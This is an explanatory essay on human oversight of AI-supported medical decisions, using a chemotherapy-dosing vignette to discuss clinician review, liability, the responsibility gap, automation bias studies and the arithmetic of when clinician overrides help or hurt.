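# Human oversight of AI-supported medical decisions and accountability when patients are harmed

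## How an AI recommendation becomes a medical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, such as the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy. Newer versions rely on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly models that have learned statistical patterns from large collections of patient records, scans or text. They advise on harder questions, such as which disease best explains a set of symptoms, how large a dose a patient should get, or whether a patient fits a clinical trial. A clinician normally checks the advice before it affects the patient. This check is one form of human oversight, which includes all the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does.

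A clinician can accept bad advice from an AI system or reject good advice, and either mistake can injure the patient. If it does, someone has to determine who was responsible and who pays.

### Ella's case

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) gives the example of a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI tool to help set the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The tool recommends a dose, her doctor either follows the recommendation or does not, and the treatment harms her.

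In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) presented the case to members of the American public. Their tool, Oncology-AI, has all the relevant regulatory approvals. After reading the patient's file, it recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg every three weeks. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested a version in the United States and Germany that names the patient Ella and describes Oncology-AI as the hospital's default system rather than an experimental one. The physician can follow or reject either recommendation, which makes four versions of the story.

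| Oncology-AI recommends | The doctor | Ella receives | With hindsight, the advice was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | accepts | Standard dose | wrong for her |
| Standard dose | rejects | Non-standard dose | right for her |
| Non-standard dose | accepts | Non-standard dose | wrong for her |
| Non-standard dose | rejects | Standard dose | right for her |

A clinician's decision not to follow an AI recommendation is called an override. The last column follows a point that Tobia and colleagues make about their four scenarios. Ella is harmed in all of them, so a doctor who accepted the AI's advice followed bad advice, and a doctor who overrode it rejected good advice. Nobody in the scenarios knew at the time whether the advice was good.

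Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants to assume that the doctor's decision led to Ella's deterioration. In a real lawsuit, she would have to prove this, which could be the hardest part of her claim because ovarian cancer might have progressed on either dose.

### From the patient's file to the order

A dosing tool would typically base its recommendation for Ella on her age, weight, kidney function, blood counts, tumour type and earlier treatment. Staff entered most of this data in her record for other purposes. If someone mistyped her weight, or a blood test from another hospital never reached the file, the tool has no way to detect the error or the gap.

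From those data, the model estimates, for example, the chance that the tumour will shrink at each dose and the chance of serious side effects. To turn these estimates into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much extra toxicity is acceptable for a better chance of shrinking the tumour, and write that decision into the software as a rule. This is a medical and partly moral judgement, and the developer's staff may have made it years before Ella fell ill.

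The software then displays its recommendation to her doctor. She might see only a dose, or a dose with a confidence estimate, some reasons and the standard dose for comparison. The reasons may explain little. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, notes that many models are "black boxes" whose recommendations even experts cannot explain in detail. If the software fills in the order form with the recommended dose, accepting it takes one click, while overriding it means retyping the dose and perhaps writing an explanation. This design could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even against other evidence.

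The recommendation becomes a medical decision when the doctor signs an order. Until then, the doctor can choose another dose, ask a colleague or wait for more tests. With chemotherapy, a pharmacist and a nurse usually check the order before the patient receives the drug. But if they know the dose came from an approved system, their checks may be less independent than they appear.

Ella's record will show what the doctor ordered. A court may later also want to know what appeared on the screen and why the doctor agreed or disagreed with it, but whether the record includes this depends on how the hospital set up the system.

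### Who has the last word

Ella's doctor uses assistive AI, which gives advice but leaves the decision to a clinician. Iong describes a common example from radiology, in which software analyzes an image and suggests a diagnosis, and a radiologist confirms or rejects it. The clinician sees the patient's case and the software's suggestion together and can compare them.

Other systems filter or rank what the clinician sees. Software may move scans with a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of a radiologist's list, or search thousands of records and pass on twenty patients who seem to fit a trial. Clinicians still decide every case that reaches them, but they can't correct the software when it wrongly leaves out a patient they never see. An oncology system could likewise list three treatment plans as suitable for Ella and leave out a fourth that would have served her better, without anyone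 noticing.

Autonomous AI acts, or issues a final result, within limits people set beforehand and without a clinician approving each case. Some insulin pumps adjust a diabetic patient's dose through the day within a permitted range, and some eye-screening systems report on diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the photograph. Iong imagines more ambitious systems as the technology develops, such as triage bots that make referrals and robots that operate alone. An autonomous Oncology-AI might send ordinary doses straight to the pharmacy and call the doctor only when a dose fell outside a set range. Human oversight would then consist of choosing that range well and watching the results across many patients, with nobody looking at Ella's case in particular.

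In practice, people disagree about which systems belong where. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 about "agentic" AI, the industry's word for systems that plan and carry out several steps with little human intervention. The interviewees did not agree on what the word covers. Vendors promised autonomy, but the systems ran under near-total human oversight for safety, regulatory and liability reasons. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion lets developers, hospitals and regulators each blame someone else when a system fails. The sample was small, and some interviewees were found through others, so the study cannot show how common each arrangement is. Still, the interviews are a good reason to ignore a product's label and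 ask what would happen to the patient if no clinician did anything.

### What each party knows and controls

The developer is the company that builds and supplies the AI system and controls its design, instructions and updates. It has never met the patient, Ella, but it knows, or could find out, which patients the training data covered, how the model performed in tests and where it tends to fail.

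The deployer is the hospital, practice or health system that puts the AI system into use. Ella's hospital chose Oncology-AI, made it the default, and decided how to train the staff and how much time they get per patient. It can also track what happens to people who receive the recommended doses. The deployer is often the only party able to notice that a tool which did well in the developer's tests does badly on its own wards, but it may not check.

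The clinician knows the patient, including details that aren't in the file, and controls the treatment order, but usually cannot inspect the model. The doctor who signs for Ella's dose may therefore know less about why the system recommended it than anyone else in the chain except Ella. Ella knows her own symptoms and how much risk she would accept for a chance of living longer, and she can refuse treatment, but she may not know that software was involved in the choice.

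Regulators and insurers can also change what the hospital buys and how cautiously its staff behave, though neither takes part in the doctor's decision. A regulator sees the evidence a developer submits and later reports of malfunctions, and can restrict a product or take it off the market. An insurer sees claims, usually years after the event, and controls the price and terms of cover.

### Regulation, liability and discipline

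Regulation aims to prevent harm by setting conditions that a product or hospital must meet, mostly before any patient is injured. Liability concerns who pays after an injury. Professional discipline concerns whether a clinician is fit to practise, and a disciplinary body can restrict or end a doctor's career without compensating the patient. The same event can have a different outcome under each. Oncology-AI has its approvals, but Ella was still harmed, and the approvals do not settle whether her doctor was careless.

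A September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England. Sokol also reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals alleging that doctors misused AI systems. These claims and referrals are complaints, not findings, and Sokol's article is the only source for them.

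Most claims against a doctor are for negligence. The patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her harm. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that the United States and Germany broadly share this framework. Courts usually judge breach against the standard of care, which is the care that a reasonably competent clinician would give in the same circumstances. A bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach, because competent doctors lose patients too. The law has only begun to settle how this standard applies to a doctor who had advice from an AI system.

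Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. It is often strict, meaning that the injured person must prove the defect and its link to her injury, but not carelessness. Ella might argue that Oncology-AI was defective because it recommended a harmful dose for patients like her. She can argue this only if the doctor followed the advice, not if the doctor overrode a correct recommendation, since in that case the product worked.

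Informed consent is a patient's agreement to treatment after being told what matters to the choice. A claim about consent differs from a claim about the quality of treatment, because a doctor can choose a defensible dose, give it correctly and still fail to tell the patient that it is five times the usual amount. It is less clear whether the doctor must also mention that software suggested the dose.

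### Why the question presses now

On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, and the company publicised the results the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO works in steps (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026), whereas most medical AI takes in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once and produces a diagnosis. It simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask, which tests to order and how to revise their working diagnosis after each result.

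*SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes how the Microsoft team tested its diagnostic system. The system gets a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions or order tests, and a second program, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case report. If the report does not contain a requested test, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result. Once the system gives its final diagnosis, a third program scores it against the true one on a scale of 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

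The team used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more typical ones from emergency department records. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to the passages of the paper in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The physicians could use textbooks and online references; without them, they were right 22% of the time. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and physicians 46.8%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap in another 2026 study, in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

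If both scores hold for the same set of hard cases, then in at least 47 of every 100 MAI-DxO is right and a doctor working alone is wrong, however their errors overlap, and in at most 17 the doctor is right and MAI-DxO is wrong. Human oversight is meant to catch those 17 or fewer cases, but a doctor who overrode MAI-DxO at every disagreement would do far more harm than good.

That reasoning is limited because the study did not test whether physicians could spot flaws in someone else's diagnosis, which is a different task from producing one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) lists other limits: the physicians worked individually, the comparison left out specialist teams, and simulated cases cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact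 with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which polled 1,692 physicians in January and February, found that 72% had already brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 38% in 2023. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* repeats the widely quoted figure that 81% of American physicians use AI in their work, which is slightly too high because it includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.

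Much of this use happens away from the bedside of patients like Ella. Physicians most often used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and notes (30%). Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, but among physicians who considered diagnostic assistance relevant to their practice, 45% were already using it or expected to by the end of 2026. The American Medical Association also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability ranked highest, with 31% of respondents putting them first.

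## What makes human oversight meaningful

The doctor who signs Ella's chemotherapy order should catch a wrong dose before it reaches Ella and be able to answer for the dose afterwards. A hospital can get one of these without the other. If the doctor signs every AI recommendation without reading it, her name is on all of them but she catches no errors. A second program that compares each dose with published limits may catch many errors, but Ella's family can't hold it accountable.

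Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system. For accountability, *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that patients and clinicians should be able to find out who is responsible for an AI-assisted decision, ask for a human to reconsider it, learn the reasons for it, and obtain a remedy if it caused avoidable harm.

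### What the reviewer needs

To catch an error, the doctor has to notice it and then act on it. Gaube and colleagues treat noticing as signal detection, in which a reviewer gathers cues that something is wrong until she has enough evidence to step in. She can miss an error because the cues never reach her, or because she overlooks or misreads them. Even when she notices it, she may be unable to act because she lacks permission, skill or a workable alternative. Six practical conditions follow.

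She needs relevant information, including the facts about Ella that the tool relied on. A dose based on a mistyped weight may look reasonable, and she can catch the mistake only if she sees the weight.

She needs competence in both oncology and how the tool fails. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an article in which Nicholson Price, one of the legal scholars behind Ella's case, describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospital where its makers developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. A radiologist would not have suspected this from knowledge of lungs alone.

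A clinician needs time to read the blood results, work out a dose and compare it with the AI's recommendation. She also needs the authority to refuse the recommendation without penalty. An override can require extra typing, which is a small penalty. Gaube and colleagues mention another, productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

The doctor's judgement has to be independent of the machine's. Suppose Oncology-AI recommends the wrong dose for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and a doctor who works out the dose before looking at the screen would object to 80 of those 100. If looking at the screen first prevents half of those objections, she catches 40 errors and misses 60 instead of 20. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that physicians who see a system's diagnosis first will work backwards to fit their own to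 it. One remedy they suggest is a system that only reacts to the physician's diagnosis.

Finally, her decision must be able to affect the outcome. An override achieves nothing if the infusion has already started, or if the clinic depends so heavily on the tool that nobody can calculate a dose without it.

Objecting more often does not always make a doctor a better check on the tool. Suppose the doctor in the example also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 patients, she corrects 80 bad doses and wrongly changes 45 good ones, which is a gain if the two mistakes are equally harmful. If the developer then improves the tool so that it is wrong for only 10 patients in 1,000, the same habits lead her to correct 8 doses and wrongly change about 50, so on the same assumption her oversight now does more harm than good. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding aim of oversight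 as synergy, in which the reviewer corrects errors and leaves sound output alone, so that human and machine together outperform either one. Synergy becomes harder to achieve as the tool improves.

Being answerable requires slightly different conditions. The doctor must have had a real choice, so authority and effect matter just as much. She also needs information, competence and some time to be able to give reasons for her decision. Independence matters less. A doctor who followed Oncology-AI because she knew it had done well in several hundred patients like Ella can defend that reliance even if she never worked out a dose herself. Answerability also requires a named reviewer and a record of the review. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and what power to reverse it, and how they document the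 review.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four requirements from van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A doctor could have all four and still miss errors because she read the system's answer before forming her own.

### Approval, live monitoring and audit

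A hospital can have a person check the AI system before its output takes effect, while the system is acting, or afterwards. Ella's doctor checks beforehand by approving each dose.

In live monitoring, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an automated insulin pump monitored by the patient. She follows her glucose trend on a display and compares it with how she feels. If something seems wrong, she can give herself insulin by hand, check her blood with a finger prick or switch the automation off. Software that carries out a chain of clinical tasks is harder to monitor. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that clinicians may need to see the software's current state, what it has done, what it will do next and when it should stop. People are also poor at long stretches of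 passive watching because their attention fades.

In a later audit, people examine many patients' cases together. Clinicians and the manufacturer might review the pump's logs every three months and after any safety incident. An audit comes too late to help those patients, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows.

| Condition | Approval of each case | Live monitoring | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
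| Relevant information | Good on the patient, often poor on the tool's record | Good if the display shows current and planned actions | Good on patterns, poor on anything missing from the logs |
| Competence | Mostly clinical | Clinical, plus skill with the controls | Can combine clinicians, engineers and statisticians |
| Time | Scarce | Plenty until something goes wrong, then very little | Ample |
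| Authority to refuse | Usually formal, sometimes costly to use | Depends on a stop control that works | Strong if auditors can suspend the tool |
| Independent judgement | Only if the clinician decides first | Weak, because the system has already acted | Strong if auditors judge cases without seeing the output |
| Effect on the outcome | Can protect this patient | Can limit harm under way | Protects only later patients |

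No single kind of oversight meets every condition, so hospitals need to combine them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that highlights possible bleeding on head CT scans and estimates the probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist compares this with the image, earlier scans and the patient's history, corrects the report if the tool is wrong, and passes on recurring errors. Senior radiologists and safety staff review the tool's results every week or month, including false alarms and cases in which colleagues overrode it. They can restrict it to certain patient groups or suspend it. Compliance officers and regulators check whether the hospital and the developer comply with the tool's approval and contract, and can demand retraining or withdraw certification.

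A radiologist reassured by a clear result may overlook a bleed that the tool also missed. Averages can hide a small number of very serious errors from safety staff, and regulators may receive reports late. The framework came from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and the team tried it on paper in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnostics. In the hiring example, the team found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The team did not measure whether hospitals that adopt the framework harm fewer patients.

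### Three hard cases

A radiologist might have the images, the skill to read them and the authority to change every word of the chest X-ray reports that software drafts for her. But if she has to sign 120 reports in four hours, she has only two minutes for each, and the draft is on the screen before she starts. If the software makes a serious mistake in one report in 200, more than half of her sessions will contain no such mistake, so she will rarely see careful reading make a difference. In a *Lancet* viewpoint excerpted in *Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call oversight under such constraints "symbolic reassurance". They add that in many poorer countries clinicians have so many patients that continuous human review is unrealistic.

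The hospital could shorten the radiologist's queue, or hide the software's draft report for a random share of images until she has recorded her own reading. If it does neither, it should treat the software as autonomous and audit it accordingly, because her signature would otherwise make the reports look better checked than they are.

Now suppose that Ella develops a fever after chemotherapy, and the ward's software warns of a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but displays only a score. Her doctor can assess Ella by examining her and ordering blood tests, but can't assess the alert without knowing what triggered it. It may reflect a test result the doctor hasn't seen yet, or a temperature that a nurse entered in the wrong patient's record. If the doctor disagrees with the score, she can't tell whether she has missed something.

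Displaying the inputs, with the time of each, would solve much of this without explaining the model's inner workings. Explanations of the model are less dependable. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites research suggesting that they can give clinicians a false sense of justification. Evidence of the system's reliability may be more useful. A doctor who knows how often the alert has been right in patients like Ella has a reason to act on it, even if nobody can say how the system reached the score.

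The third case is software that clears some patients' scans without a doctor looking at them. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a system that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans and sends uncertain cases to a radiologist. Users must also be able to override the system, for instance by referring a poor-quality image to a radiologist. This safeguard works only if someone looks at the image, but the system is meant to spare radiologists that work.

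Case-by-case approval meets none of the conditions for the scans that the system removes, so oversight of those scans depends on audits. Radiologists would have to read a large random sample of them. If they read 300 and find no missed cancer, they can be about 95% confident that the system misses cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 removed scans. Even if the radiologists make no mistakes, 10,000 removed scans could still include almost 100 missed cancers. Because no doctor made a decision about these patients, the people who set the threshold for removing scans and approved its use are accountable for missed cancers.

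### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what such systems do. The classic argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
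3. A learning machine can change its own rules while it operates, and a neural network stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can inspect directly.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control what the machine will do in a particular case.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, it is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic, so society has to accept the gap. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false diagnosis may suffer badly, but the programmer did the best anyone could and was open about the system's limits.

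In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea because the system is intended for places where no expert is available. Ella's hospital has oncologists, so his reason doesn't apply to her case. It more or less applies to the radiologist with 120 reports, since an expert with no time to look is not really available either.

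The third premise is also weaker for some medical software. If the developer freezes Oncology-AI's model before selling it, the model does not change while clinicians are using it, although nobody may be able to explain its individual recommendations.

The main reply to Matthias is that the first premise requires control over the wrong thing. Although the developer cannot predict that Oncology-AI will recommend the wrong dose for Ella, it can predict that the tool will be wrong for some patients, estimate how many, find out which groups fare worst and decide whether to sell it. The hospital decides whether to use the tool, for whom and with what checks. These are ordinary choices that people can explain and defend. Iong concludes that every use of AI in healthcare should come with a clear assignment of responsibility to identifiable people or organisations.

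This reply works better for answerability than for blame. Even if the developer tested carefully and the hospital monitored carefully, Ella may get a bad dose. She can then get an explanation, and perhaps compensation, but there may be no one who deserves blame. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues quote Habli and colleagues' finding that none of the actors in AI-assisted care "robustly fulfill the traditional conditions of moral accountability". Matthias himself said in a 2023 interview with The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

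### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what kind of control would keep people responsible. They start from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments had endorsed "meaningful human control" without defining it. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee this kind of control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but lacks the information and the options to steer it.

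On one account, meaningful human control has two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. A name on a form isn't enough, because this person must have "a proper moral understanding" of the system, a requirement quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians.

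Suppose Ella would rather have a few good months at home than a slightly better chance of shrinking the tumour. If Oncology-AI cannot take this preference into account, its recommendation does not track a reason that should matter, however accurate its predictions are. Her doctor can make up for this, but only if the doctor knows that the tool leaves out Ella's preference. Whose reasons the system should track is a further question, because Ella, her doctor and the hospital's finance department may want different things.

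On this account, control can be meaningful without someone approving every case. An insulin pump could satisfy both conditions if it responds to the patient's needs and settings, and if its designers and the patient's clinician understand what it can and cannot do. The radiologist signing 120 reports could fail to meet either condition despite approving each one.

### Blame without control

When a system that nobody clearly controlled fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish's work when they warn that badly designed oversight can turn individual overseers into scapegoats. The responsibility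 gap and the crumple zone can both arise when a person is present but not in control, although they look like opposite problems.

Elish's term concerns blame, but Lawton and colleagues make a similar claim about legal liability. They warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, facing legal claims that would otherwise fall on those who built or bought the system. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, in which physicians bear responsibility both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Courts, contracts and insurance vary in how much of the cost they place on the individual doctor, but a complaint or lawsuit is a burden even when an employer or insurer covers the damages.

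### A second opinion when doctor and AI disagree

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a rule meant to keep both the benefits of AI and a clear line of responsibility. If an AI system's diagnosis agrees with the physician's, she may proceed. If it contradicts hers, she must ask another physician.

Kempt and Nagel's argument starts from how doctors use each other's opinions. When two physicians disagree, they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more tests. An AI system can't take part in this exchange, so the physician has to accept or reject a diagnosis she can neither confirm nor refute, and justify her decision either way. Kempt and Nagel compare this to getting a conflicting diagnosis from a respected colleague who dies before explaining it. They think it would be wrong to simply adopt the dead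 colleague's view, however good his record, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement between a doctor and an AI system also needs justification. The two may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and the doctor cannot tell when this has happened. If agreement also requires a second human opinion, AI slows diagnosis and the rule no longer serves its purpose.

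Agreement between a doctor and an AI tool can be good evidence that a decision is right, even without an exchange of reasons. Suppose each chooses the right one of two doses 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on the right dose in 64% of cases and on the wrong one in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, either is equally likely to be right, and a third opinion is worth having. But if the doctor simply copies the tool, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. A milder form of this problem arises if the tool was trained on doctors' past decisions and tends to make the same mistakes. Kempt and Nagel's rule is therefore reasonable only if the doctor commits to a decision before seeing the tool's answer.

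Pozzi and colleagues test the rule on an invented emergency. A 75-year-old with a history of stomach or bowel bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr. Parker, prefers close monitoring. Waiting for a colleague could delay urgent treatment, and the colleague might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that Dr. Parker and the system may each be partly right. She could reconsider and settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed.

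The rule would suit Ella better, since an oncologist can usually find a colleague before the next three-weekly treatment. A hospital would still have to pay for the colleague's time and decide how large a difference in dose counts as a disagreement.

### Should the clinician stay in the loop?

*Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ* by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), sharply criticises relying on clinicians to oversee AI. It describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she takes to be a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the tool's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay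 and the specialist may be liable.

Regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this assumes clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients, when they already work at the limits of their time and attention. They believe this shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

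The objection becomes stronger as AI improves. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform humans with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that such tasks do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

A clinician may know things about a patient that an AI system does not have in its data. Dr. Parker knew that her patient was stable and that the patient feared another bleed after bad experiences with blood thinners. The AI system had data on how similar patients had fared. Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians notice what patients say in their own way, even when it may not fit any category in the software, and that experienced doctors have a trained sense for when something is wrong. A clinician can also give the patient reasons and change the plan when she objects.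 Patients seem to want a clinician's oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. The survey is evidence of what patients expect, but it does little to show whether the oversight makes them safer.

These arguments support giving clinicians the tasks they are good at, but not making them guarantors of software whose training data they cannot inspect. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that developers document the system's limits and validate updates, hospitals test and monitor it locally, and clinicians interpret its output for the individual patient. The Regulatory Review reports that Price also wants clear, limited roles for clinicians in the short term. In the longer term, he would have developers test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight, and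 experts audit random samples once the systems are in use.

In Ella's case, her doctor would check the facts in her file, ask how much toxicity she is willing to accept, and adjust the dose if the tool has left something out. The hospital would check whether Oncology-AI works for patients like her. Testing the tool without doctors should show whether it is safe only when a doctor catches its mistakes, before the hospital makes it the default.

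## How well clinicians catch AI errors

A doctor who reviews AI recommendations acts as a filter that can add errors as well as remove them. The result depends on three rates: e, the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong; c, the share of those errors that the doctor catches; and w, the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

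e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If an AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and a clinician corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly changes a share w of the AI's correct answers, the final share of wrong answers is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. The first term is the AI errors she misses, and the second is the errors she introduces. Without her review, the share would be e, so review reduces errors only if w is below ec/(1 − e).

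Suppose Oncology-AI recommends doses for 1,000 patients and 5% of the doses are wrong. Without review, there are 50 errors. If oncologists catch 40% of them, they correct 20 and miss 30. If they also override 5% of the 950 good doses, they add 47.5 errors and the total rises to 77.5. If they override only 1% of the good doses, they add 9.5 errors and the total falls to 39.5. The total stays at 50 if they override about 2.1% of the good doses, or 20 of 950.

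The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. When w is 5%, the oncologists prevent 20 errors and cause 47.5, but their oversight is still worthwhile if the errors they prevent are, on average, more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the ones they cause. That is plausible if they mostly stop overdoses and their own mistakes mostly leave patients on the standard dose.

The formula also assumes that overriding a correct recommendation always produces an error, but a doctor who slightly adjusts a good dose may arrive at another good dose. It further assumes that a doctor who catches an error always corrects it, but a doctor can be right to distrust a diagnosis and still replace it with another wrong one.

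### Following wrong advice

Automation bias lowers c. The best-known measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it occurs in a clinic, because the AI was fake, it erred far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

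Later experiments used real language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

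Physicians who received flawed AI advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the sound advice in the other three cases helped both groups equally, the gap in the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

Other studies report rates that look much lower, partly because they divide by all AI-assisted readings rather than only those where the AI was wrong. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so its wrong answers did harm 10% of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked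 pathologists whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they abandoned a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. To measure how well its doctors catch AI errors, a hospital has to count the errors first and then how many of them the doctors caught.

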